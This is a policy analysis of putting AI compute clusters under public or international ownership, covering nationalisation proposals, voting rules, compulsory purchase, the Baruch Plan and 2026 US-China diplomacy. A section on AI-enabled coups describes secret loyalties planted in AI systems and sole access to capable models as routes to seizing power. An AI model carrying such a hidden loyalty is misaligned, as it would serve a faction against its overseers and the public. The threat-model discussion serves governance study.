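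Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, make a more conditional proposal. They point out that the founders of both companies feared unrestrained corporate AI but built corporations that zealously guard their investors' interests. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said building AGI might be better as a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory.

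Adam Thierer argues the opposite in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejects both "hard" nationalisation, in which the state owns the companies, and "soft" nationalisation, in which it takes shares or part of the profits. Like the earlier argument for several laboratories, his relies on competition to find ideas that work. He argues that officials who co-owned AI systems would be choosing which firms and technical approaches deserved support. He would rather address the risks through broad-based taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

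A tool-only regime already forbids general, autonomous systems, however much customers want them, but Thierer's objection still applies to permitted work. If five medical-imaging companies all had to use one facility, its operator could decide which survived by choosing whom to serve first, even if the state owned none of the companies.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the largest AI companies to pay a one-time tax of 50%, in shares, to a public fund. The government would also get seats on their boards and the power to block decisions it considered harmful, according to *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) in Reason, a libertarian magazine. Sanders argues that the public has a claim to AI because it was built on generations of books, computer code and conversations. Reason replies that influence does not create ownership. The case for an exclusive facility does not depend on Sanders's argument,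 since governments restrict explosives without claiming to have invented them. His argument matters more for how the benefits are shared, though if the whole world supplied the raw material, it is hard to see why only Americans should receive the dividend.

In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026), Kalash, a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposes a much smaller public stake. Governments would hold perhaps 1% to 5% of companies through a separate public fund. They would have few or no votes and no power over what models produce. In return for public computing power, energy or contracts, companies would also offer benefits such as cheap computing time for universities. Some governments are already moving this way. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5%, and Canada plans to buy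 stakes in its most promising AI firms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada to Provide Funding, Buy Equity Stakes in AI Startups* (2026).

Passive stakes would suit a licensed market, where the regulator controls dangerous work through the licence and the fund collects money for the public. They do little for consent or fair procedure. Kalash also warns that a state may hesitate to investigate a company it partly owns. A government that owned 5% of a $1 trillion licensee would lose $10 billion if a shutdown order reduced the company's value by a fifth. He would therefore not let any ministry that regulates or buys AI hold the shares.

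### How one project could help someone seize power

A few people could use a single facility to take over the government, which is a more serious objection than Thierer's concern about what a government would do to the market. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work. Leaders might deploy systems loyal to them personally, someone might build a secret loyalty into a system that others then used widely, or a small group might have sole access to the capabilities most useful in a coup.

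An exclusive facility makes sole access much easier. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains how it could also increase the other dangers. A secret loyalty would be harder to discover without rival developers, who have the expertise and motive to expose one another's misconduct. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best systems, which gives the rest of society some of the same capabilities, whereas a monopoly could keep its best systems to itself. A single project would probably also have closer ties to the government, because a president would not have to divide limited attention among several.

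Forethought concludes that centralising Western AI development would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It stresses that this judgement is very uncertain and that a well-designed project might be much less dangerous than a badly designed one. It also expects Western centralisation to prompt China to speed up.

Most concerns about who controls the facility involve AI that can replace people at nearly any job. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* speculates that the first project to develop superintelligence might quickly build an army or disarm every other military power. A facility that trained only protein and weather models would not give its director that kind of power. But narrow systems for hacking or surveillance would be useful in a coup, and the facility's chips could also train forbidden models. If the facility ran most of a country's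 permitted AI services, its director could cut off a hostile newspaper or a rebellious province.

A coup could also happen in a licensed market, because the head of a private company could build a secret loyalty into its AI systems or work with a president who wanted to stay in office. But with several licensees, the plotters would have to outcompete, recruit or deceive people who had similar systems and strong reasons to report them.

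### Divided authority, several sites and foreign colleagues

Dividing authority over the facility could prevent any single office from using it alone. Suppose the chips run only if three of five governments supply their parts of a key, and each government has a 5% chance over ten years of coming under a leader who would misuse the facility. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least three do is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a facility under one government.

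Too many vetoes would keep the facility from doing its work. Suppose five governments share control, and each independently refuses 20% of legitimate requests. A legitimate request then succeeds 94% of the time if it needs three approvals, but only 33% if it needs all five.

Divided authority works only if the project's leaders can't ignore it. Forethought asks what would concretely stop a project from disregarding its checks once it had great power. A court order might not, if the leaders already controlled the police. Checks that rely on chips and keys in other countries are harder to ignore, but as noted earlier, a host country has plenty of time to break into hardware on its own territory.

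Another reply is to build several facilities with separate directors and let each examine the others' models. The United States did something similar with nuclear weapons when it opened a second design laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952, partly to compete with Los Alamos. The two have long reviewed each other's work. Two public AI laboratories could restore some of the expertise that would be lost without private rivals, but they would be a weaker safeguard if both directors answered to the same president.

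Multinational staff would make a conspiracy harder, because anyone planning a coup in one country would have to hide it from colleagues who had no reason to support it. This would help only if the staff could inspect the finished models and the training data. Just a few people might be able to insert a secret loyalty into a model, and strict limits on who can see which work could keep everyone else from noticing.

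Forethought also suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access, while barring the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. These rules would spread the benefits, but a government could repeal them. A competing laboratory is a more durable check because it has its own reasons to keep operating.

### One vote each, or votes by use

If several governments share control, they need a rule for settling disagreements. CERN gives each member state one vote in its council, although contributions depend on national income. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and has the same vote as countries that pay less than 1%. Most decisions need a simple majority, and admitting a new member requires unanimity. States can accept this partly because losing a vote on particle physics does not threaten their security. It is hard to imagine the United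 States closing its private clusters and then accepting the same vote as every other member on which models the shared facility may train.

The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded the international organisation Intelsat in 1964 to build a global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Intelsat's interim rules weighted votes by expected use, based on international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes. The traffic figures included domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share.

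New members diluted everyone's votes, but the rules guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%, enough to block any decision. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans had to win over at least some Europeans. If members still disagreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for certain matters, including budgets and launches. The Europeans could therefore delay such decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

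The United States got its initial terms in Intelsat by promising to renegotiate them later. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped its votes at 40%, gradually ended an American company's management of the system, and gave each member one vote in an assembly. Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969, but it faced growing competition from the 1970s onwards, and its members privatised it in 2001.

If an AI facility weighted votes by use, a member could gain influence by running pointless jobs, and the largest user would have the most say over limits on its own work. Members could instead base votes on agreed contributions and revise them every few years.

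### Three members with 100 votes

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose a facility has three members, X, Y and Z, with 45, 35 and 20 votes. The Banzhaf index measures each member's influence by listing every group that could pass a proposal and counting how often the member is decisive, meaning that the group would fail without it.

| Votes needed | Groups that can pass a proposal | Influence of X, Y and Z |
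|---|---|---|
| 51 | Any two members, or all three | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 65 | X and Y, X and Z, or all three | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| 70 | X and Y, or all three | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 81 | All three only | 33%, 33%, 33% |

Under a simple majority, Z has as much influence as X despite having fewer than half as many votes, because any two members can outvote the third. At a quota of 65, X has a veto, because Y and Z have only 55 votes together. At a quota of 70, Z is powerless, because X and Y can win without Z, and X and Z's combined 65 votes are no longer enough. A quota of 81 gives every member a veto, which makes Z equal to the others again.

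A member can have a vote that never affects the outcome, as Luxembourg did in the original European Economic Community. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 of 17 votes, and Luxembourg had one. Every other member had two or four, so their votes in favor always added up to an even number. They could never total exactly 11, the only case in which Luxembourg's vote would have changed the result.

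The index treats every possible alliance as equally likely, but some members will nearly always vote together. If X and Y are close military allies, Z may have little influence even under a simple majority.

The facility could also require more votes for some decisions than for others, since a mistaken training run could do far more damage than a mistaken pause, which wastes some computing time. The charter might let any member halt a run for 30 days but require all three to agree before raising the compute cap. A member could halt runs just to win concessions elsewhere, so the others would need a way to end a pause after an independent review.

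### An Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill adapts the satellite model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The United States would found the project with the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, which is a form of contractor operation. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding states. Every founding state's leaders would have access to kill switches, and two thirds of the founding states would have to agree to decrypt a model.

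Votes would be proportional to shares in the project. The United States would get 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would be for all countries in good standing, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

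The two-thirds vote would not always protect the allies. Companies could buy some of the 23%, but their shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all of it, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could win a two-thirds vote by itself. The allies' protection therefore comes mainly from the second requirement, that six of the nine founders agree. MacAskill's summary includes that requirement, but his draft treaty text mentions only the two-thirds vote. Any allied government considering the plan should insist that the treaty include both requirements.

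MacAskill acknowledges that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. He considers the plan more legitimate than a purely American project but less legitimate than one led by the United Nations. He still prefers it to a UN project because he thinks the latter would be less feasible and more likely to require concessions to authoritarian states. He offers the design tentatively and expects many of its details to be wrong.

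The project's purpose also conflicts with a tool-only regime, because it would eventually build superintelligence. Members would need its approval only for training runs above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's cap. The draft treaty is therefore partly a licensing system in which the largest developer also issues the licences. A facility for narrow models could still use the voting rules, with a different mandate and a separate licensing body.

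### The seabed enterprise

The law of the sea combines a public operator with licensed private ones. A 1982 United Nations convention declared the minerals of the deep ocean floor the common heritage of mankind. It created an authority that would license mining companies and have its own mining organisation, the Enterprise. A company applying for a licence had to identify an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The authority would license one half to the company and reserve the other for the Enterprise or developing countries.

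The United States and other industrial countries objected, partly because miners would have had to sell their technology to the Enterprise and states would have had to help finance it. A 1994 agreement dropped these obligations and required the Enterprise to begin with joint ventures. It also changed the voting rules in the authority's council. When consensus fails, an important decision now needs a two-thirds majority, and a majority within any of four groups can block it. Three of the groups, which represent the largest consumers, investors and mineral exporters, have four members each, so three states can be enough to block a decision.

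The United States still did not join the treaty, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters. The authority could not stop a powerful state outside the treaty from issuing its own permits. The Enterprise had not mined anything by 2025, and its right to half of the sites was of little use because it had neither money nor technology.

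A parallel system for AI would let companies keep licensed clusters but require them to support a public one. For example, a licensee with 100,000 chips might have to provide another 10,000 for universities and poorer countries. Requiring an equal number, as the seabed rule did with sites, would roughly double the licensee's spending on chips. This would provide a check on private operators and a way to share benefits, but inspectors would still have to examine what every licensed cluster was running.

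### Bostrom's shareholders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would leave the development of AGI to one or more companies and open their shares to investors everywhere. In his example, anyone could buy shares with one vote each, but shares with ten or a thousand votes might be available only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. No single foreign country could own more than perhaps 20%. The host government would regulate the company and could stop it from training or releasing a model, but would promise not to nationalise it.

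Bostrom argues that a company with shareholders worldwide would be more inclusive than an American state project. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and close to 1 if one person has everything. If a fraction p of the world's people divide all the benefits equally and the rest get nothing, the coefficient is 1 − p. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's people, so if they shared all the benefits equally, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, which is still very unequal but slightly less so.

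A multinational facility can do better under the same formula. The nine founding states in MacAskill's plan contain about 9% of the world's people, so dividing the benefits equally among their citizens would give 0.91, about the same as the stock market. Adding China would reduce this to about 0.73. In practice, neither a multinational project nor an American one would divide its benefits equally.

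People with more money could also buy more votes. Bostrom notes that the richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth and that three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in large American companies. He replies that poor people would have even less influence over most realistic alternatives, and that governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf. He also expects wide ownership to protect against a seizure of power, because influential people in many countries would lose money if a government took over the company.

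This model is fairly close to a licensed market, and Bostrom allows for a version in which the government licenses only one company. The model could start sooner than a treaty organisation because companies and stock exchanges already exist. However, shareholders would invest in the hope of very large profits from AGI, so they would have good reason to oppose a compute cap that ruled AGI out.

Bostrom's protections against expropriation could also obstruct a regulator. He suggests putting data centres and intellectual property abroad, and giving other countries keys that could shut down the American sites. The US government could still close the sites at home, but it might not be able to reach a copy of the model overseas. A legislature that might later want public facilities would be unwise to accept these terms now.

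### States left outside

Most countries will never host an exclusive facility, and many would have little say in how one is run. The limits on other large clusters may still affect them, because a coalition that controls the chip supply can restrict countries that never signed the treaty.

Some of these countries already worry about depending on the United States. Schneier (2026) argues in *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* that an American company's data centre remains subject to American law even on Canadian soil, and he proposes a public Canadian system instead. A worldwide concentration limit might prevent Canada from building a large one, which would give it a strong claim to guaranteed access to the exclusive facility.

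Under MacAskill's proposal, non-member countries that verifiably refrain from large training runs and do not attack members would receive a share of the profits, access to approved models and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke these conditions would lose all AI-related trade. Half of the reserved 10% would go to countries in equal shares, and the other half in proportion to population.

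Suppose the project earned $100 billion a year and all 193 members of the United Nations were in good standing:

- $5 billion ÷ 193 countries ≈ $26 million per country
- $5 billion ÷ 8.2 billion people ≈ $0.61 per person

India would receive about $920 million, or 63 cents per person. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would receive roughly $2,600 per person, and the United States would receive $52 billion, or about $150 per person. The 10% would therefore be a modest payment for most of the world, even if the project were extremely profitable. A facility limited to narrow models would probably have less to distribute.

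Useful services may be worth more to these countries than dividends. The facility could reserve computing time for crop forecasts or for medical models in languages with few paying customers, and pay engineers from poorer countries to help build these services. Intelsat's rules against price discrimination are another precedent. When competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, poor countries got the lower prices too. An exclusive facility would face no such competition, so its charter would have to guarantee nonmembers the same price as members.

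These benefits also give the members power over everyone else. If hospitals in a non-member country came to rely on the facility, the members could threaten to cut them off during an unrelated trade dispute. Under MacAskill's plan, the project would decide whether a country was in good standing. An independent panel with judges from non-member states would be fairer, and the charter could require medical and emergency services to continue until the panel had ruled.

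## Moving existing clusters into public or international hands

Companies own most of the clusters that an exclusive facility would replace. A government that wanted all large clusters in public hands would have to buy, seize or close the private ones, and then decide whether to share its facility with a rival country.

### Who holds the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the private sector held 80% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, up from 40% in 2019. The capacity of private clusters grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.8 for public ones. If both rates continued through 2026, the private share would now be about 86%.

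Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to a separate Epoch AI estimate. If the US government took over their clusters, it would control most of the world's AI hardware, although some of that hardware is in other countries.

Taking over the best-known AI developers would bring few clusters into public hands. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of their compute from cloud companies, so a state that nationalised OpenAI would mostly get its models and rental contracts. Some data centres also have several owners or serve as security for loans, so a state that took them over would face claims from co-investors and lenders.

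Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI compute does not go to the top developers. Meta and Google, for instance, use AI chips to choose which advertisements people see. A concentration limit would cover these systems too, and legislators would have to decide whether to give them space in a public facility. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents newer estimates of how much compute the largest developers use, which cannot be determined from ownership figures.

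The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative put the US share of the world's AI compute in 2025 at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses Epoch's ownership data and measures compute by power, puts China's share at about 11%. In those data, "China" means companies based there, whether or not they are state-owned. On either figure, an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the world's AI compute, and one that included neither country would cover very little.

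### Compulsory purchase

The US Constitution lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, which normally means the market price. Under a 1931 law, officials with the authority to buy a site can deposit the amount they estimate it is worth with a court, and the government becomes the owner at once. The court settles the final price later.

The New Carlisle site cost an estimated $35 billion. If three quarters of that paid for chips and their connections, as in the European costing, and that equipment loses a quarter of its original value each year, the site would be worth about $22 billion after two years. A chip shortage could push the price well above that.

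Closing a private cluster may cost the government far less than acquiring it. Kansas banned the manufacture of alcohol in 1881, when Peter Mugler owned a brewery worth $10,000. The brewery was worth no more than $2,500 for any other purpose, but the Supreme Court held in 1887 that the state owed him nothing. A legislature could ban large private clusters, let the owners sell their chips in small lots, and buy only what the public facility needed. But if the legislature imposed the ban just to lower the price it would pay, a court might well value the chips as if there had been no ban.

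Buying a cluster gives the state more control than any other domestic route, because the owner decides everything that contracts leave open. But the engineers can resign, and the sale may not include the models on the machines, because a tenant may own them.

### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion on AI infrastructure over a decade, according to a confidential prospectus that Reuters saw. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, the Reuters report carried by CNA, breaks down the sum by supplier.

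| Supplier | Commitment | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Equipment leases that neither side can cancel unless the other defaults |
| Google | $111.1 billion | Payable regardless of use, April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Payable regardless of use, May 2026 to April 2036 |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Mostly cancelable with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Cancelable only if Microsoft breaches the contract, November 2026 to May 2033 |
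| AMD | More than $20 billion | Not reported |

The commitments to Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to about $414 billion, or 80% of the total. The total has probably grown since, because a later prospectus gives $542 billion to $567 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays a Fortune report.

Anthropic has promised these sums to its suppliers, and they are not an estimate of what a government would have to pay. A transfer would affect the suppliers as well as Anthropic. If the state took over an Amazon site, Amazon would lose a customer committed for ten years, and Anthropic would lose computing power that it expected to resell at a profit. UA.News reports that Anthropic earned just over $2 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026.

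American courts might compensate Amazon and leave Anthropic with nothing. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel maker's entire output for the year, and the Omnia Commercial Company lost a contract to buy some of that steel cheaply. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government had taken the steel but merely frustrated the contract, so it owed Omnia nothing. But in 1931 the Court ruled for a paper company that had lost its leased right to canal water when the government requisitioned a power plant's output. Anthropic's cloud contracts look more like Omnia's contract, while its equipment leases look more like the paper company's lease. A transfer law should settle the question in advance to avoid years of lawsuits.

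The new public owner could keep Anthropic as a tenant, but a tool-only regime would forbid most of the work Anthropic ordered the compute for. A licensed market with the same rules would disrupt these contracts almost as much. The extra cost of public ownership is the purchase price plus whatever the state owes tenants whose work would have remained legal.

### Requisition in an emergency

Requisition gives a government temporary control without permanent ownership. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most US steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled two months later that he needed authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally allowed presidents to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The Act still lets presidents make companies fill government orders first, which would get the state computing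 time but not control over what else the cluster ran.

President Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917, using wartime authority that Congress had given him. The government ran the network until March 1920, largely with the existing staff. It guaranteed each company its average operating income from the three years before July 1917, and lost more than $1 billion.

That formula would work badly for AI clusters. Colossus 2 had no computing capacity until 2025, so a three-year average would give its owner almost nothing for one of the most valuable sites in the world. Market rent would be fairer but might not be enough. The US Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha in 1942 and kept it for more than three years, and the owner could not serve its customers during that time. The Supreme Court held in 1949 that the government had to pay rent and also compensate the owner for any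 lasting loss of those customers.

Requisition would be most useful for stopping a dangerous training run while Congress decided what to do next. As a permanent arrangement, it is expensive and unstable because the owner has little reason to invest in a site it may not get back.

### Minority stakes and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill

In June 2026 President Trump confirmed that his government was considering stakes in leading AI companies, describing a concept in which the public "essentially becomes a partner" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Officials had reportedly discussed the idea with Sam Altman for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to an investment fund, which might pay a dividend to American households. OpenAI later proposed a 5% stake, which was worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, according to a CNBC report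 quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026).

A donated stake costs the taxpayer nothing, but it gives the state very little control. A shareholder with 5% of the votes cannot stop a training run or replace the managers. OpenAI also rents most of its chips, so a 5% stake in the company would not give the government 5% of a large cluster. Even a majority holding gives only indirect control, because the state chooses the directors, who instruct the staff.

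Special rights can give a government more control than its stake suggests. When Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the American government received a single "golden share" that lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. A golden share in a cloud company could require official consent before any training run above a set size. A licence condition would have the same effect, and would be better because it would bind every company equally.

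The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a Department of Energy testing programme for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers would have to take part before releasing such a system, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The programme would also prepare options for Congress in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise, and would have to consider "potential nationalization" as one of them. Any transfer of property would need another law.

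### Keeping the present operators

If the present owners stayed on as contractors to operate the clusters, services would keep running and the engineers could stay with their employer. The government would pay the purchase price plus a management fee, and would need enough experts of its own to know whether the contractor was following instructions.

The industry already divides tasks in the way such a contract would. According to UA.News, under a plan called Anthropic Direct, outside companies will supply the land, power and day-to-day operation of data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. A government could similarly acquire only the chips and leave the buildings in private hands. This would save perhaps a quarter of the price, but the government would rely on a landlord to guard the country's most sensitive hardware.

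The contractor running a cluster could have a conflict of interest. According to CNA, Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply and invest in it, also develop rival models. If Google ran the only lawful large cluster, it would schedule its competitors' work. A contractor should therefore have no products of its own that need time on the cluster, which would exclude most firms with relevant experience unless they sold those businesses.

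### How the Baruch Plan failed

Domestic ownership would leave each government free to use its clusters as it liked. The first attempt to put a comparable technology under international ownership began on 14 June 1946, when the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for atomic energy to a United Nations commission. He had added penalties to the Acheson–Lilienthal design and wanted to prevent any state from vetoing them. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal five days later.

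**Sequence.** Under the American plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, then about nine weapons, only once a system of control was working. Before then, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to uranium surveys, exposing its own efforts while its rival was still armed. Gromyko wanted a treaty that banned the bomb immediately and had every existing weapon destroyed within three months. That would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check for a secret Soviet programme, which did exist.

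Baruch insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to use its veto to block its own punishment for breaking the agreement. The Soviet Union expected to be outvoted in almost any international body of the time and saw the veto as its main protection. Baruch's demand may also have been pointless, since no vote could make a nuclear-armed state accept punishment without a war.

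Gromyko's first proposal left enforcement largely to each country's own laws. In June 1947 the Soviet Union accepted periodic inspections of declared atomic plants and special investigations of suspected violations, but still refused international ownership. Western governments thought these measures were too weak to reveal a hidden plant.

The commission approved the American approach in December 1946 by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, so the vote did not resolve the issue. The commission suspended its work in 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

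Better drafting might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945, and the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks. Historians still disagree about whether either government wanted an agreement on terms the other could have accepted.

### When a state prefers to share

Suppose states A and B can each move all their large clusters into a shared facility or keep a project of their own, perhaps in secret. The first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to A, and the second is its value to B.

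| | B shares | B keeps its own project |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A keeps its own project | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each state does best if both share. But a state that shares while the other has a hidden project gets nothing, so each will share only if it trusts the other enough. Let p be the probability, in A's estimation, that B has its own project:

- Value to A of sharing: 4(1 − p) + 0p = 4 − 4p
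- Value to A of its own project: 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p
- Sharing is better if 4 − 4p > 3 − p, which means p < 1/3

A would therefore refuse to share if it thought there was a 40% chance that B was cheating, even if B was honest and wanted to share. B would then see that A had kept its clusters, and would keep its own too. The one-third limit depends on the invented payoffs, and changing them one at a time shows which ones affect it most.

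| Change to the example | A shares if it puts the chance of a hidden project below |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Inspectors have a 50% chance of finding the project in time for A to reopen its clusters, which returns A to a value of 2 | 50% |
| A is far ahead, so its own project is worth 3 whatever B does | 25% |
| A thinks that its own project has an even chance of ending in disaster, which halves the project's value | 71% |

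On these numbers, a belief that the race itself is dangerous encourages sharing more than mediocre inspection does. Having a lead discourages sharing, and if A values its lead at 4 or more, A will never share. The United States was in a similar position in 1946 and may be in that position now.

Another problem arises if a secret project could produce a decisive advantage. Suppose that running a secret project while the other state shares is worth 5 instead of 3. Each state would then prefer to cheat even if it fully trusted the other. Inspectors could remove the temptation by finding hidden projects often enough. If they find a project with probability d, and a cheater who is caught gets only 2, cheating is worth 5(1 − d) + 2d. This is less than the 4 each state gets when both share once d exceeds one third. Even that detection rate may be hard to reach, because a determined state might be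 able to hide as many as 100,000 chips.

### The diplomacy of 2026

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence" (Trump's preferred name for AI) and a channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

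Trump's own remarks were less accommodating. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said that the United States led China by at least a year and would not slow down, and that he was "not looking to open it up". In the terms of the example, he puts a high value on the lead.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hoped to agree before the next summit on ways to share testing methods and give direct warning of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA (2026) reported that the warning mechanism was still not operating by mid-November and that communication relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

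Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

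The understanding restricts how armed forces use AI, but not who may train a model or how many chips anyone may own, and an outsider could hardly verify compliance. An incident channel could still help a later agreement, because a government that reports its own accidents gives the other government some reason to believe what it says about its clusters. So far there is no public record of either side using the channel.

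In the same week, however, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, AsiaOne reports. Disputes over these controls remained unresolved after the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December.

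On 15 November, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration. Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed it with the United States. VOA reports that the signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the ports, energy supplies and networks that AI supply chains depend on. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

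The declaration also seeks to protect private investment, so it is hardly a step towards public ownership. Its signatories could help enforce a limit on clusters by tracking chips, but they do not include Taiwan or the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based. Beijing may also see a supply-chain bloc that excludes China as preparation for an allied monopoly, which would make China less willing to give up its own clusters.

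### A project without the two largest powers

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's November 2025 blueprint proposes a multinational project that could begin without American or Chinese consent. It uses the term "bridge powers" for countries that have substantial AI talent and resources but could not sustain frontier development alone. Yoshua Bengio is one of its 29 co-authors.

The blueprint argues that such countries will otherwise have to choose between depending on foreign AI and falling behind. A foreign supplier could copy their data, raise prices or cut off service. Open models reduce the risk, but governments may stop companies from releasing the most capable ones. The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than one per member, and members would share costs and licensing rights. Eighty-seven of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar come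 from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure somewhat overstates how many the partnership could recruit, because it includes people who left for American companies long ago and may not want to return.

The blueprint's cost estimates already look too low. It projected hardware costs for a leading cluster of $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028, and warned that the method was unreliable. New Carlisle cost about six times the 2026 figure, although its price includes more than hardware. The blueprint also counted on five European gigafactories by 2027, but the EU didn't open the tender until July 2026.

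Even a successful partnership would not amount to an exclusive facility. It would not bind any of the states that have most of the compute, and it would aim to match or surpass the most capable systems, which a tool-only regime would forbid. It would also depend on American chips, according to the blueprint's notes.

It might even make an agreement between the largest powers harder. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B has a hidden project, which is low enough for A to share. If a third frontier developer joins the talks, and A thinks there is an independent 20% chance that it has a hidden project too, the chance that at least one of them is cheating is 1 − 0.8², or 36%, just above the limit of one third.

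The partnership's members would also gain staff who understand large training runs, and some of them could later serve as inspectors whom both Washington and Beijing might accept. Another benefit, according to the blueprint, is that members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold technology from everyone else. A treaty could use the partnership's sites as the first multinational facility, provided that the partnership's founding charter let members narrow its mandate.

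### Matched facilities with foreign inspectors

Two rival states that won't share a facility could each keep one of the same size and admit the other's inspectors. Each would close or take over its remaining large clusters. Neither would have to trust the other with its models, and no third country would have to host the chips.

The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on medium-range missiles let each country station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, the Americans at Votkinsk and the Soviets at Magna, Utah. They watched the gates around the clock and could check vehicles large enough to hide a banned missile. The arrangement lasted 13 years, continuing after the Soviet Union collapsed. Inspectors at the gates of an AI cluster could count the chips entering and leaving without seeing any code, but they could not tell what the chips inside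 were training.

Argentina and Brazil both built secret uranium enrichment plants under military governments. Their civilian presidents began visiting each other's plants in 1987. Each country kept its own plants, but in 1991 they set up a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to the other's sites. The leaders had built trust through the visits before they signed anything binding, and neither country was far ahead of the other.

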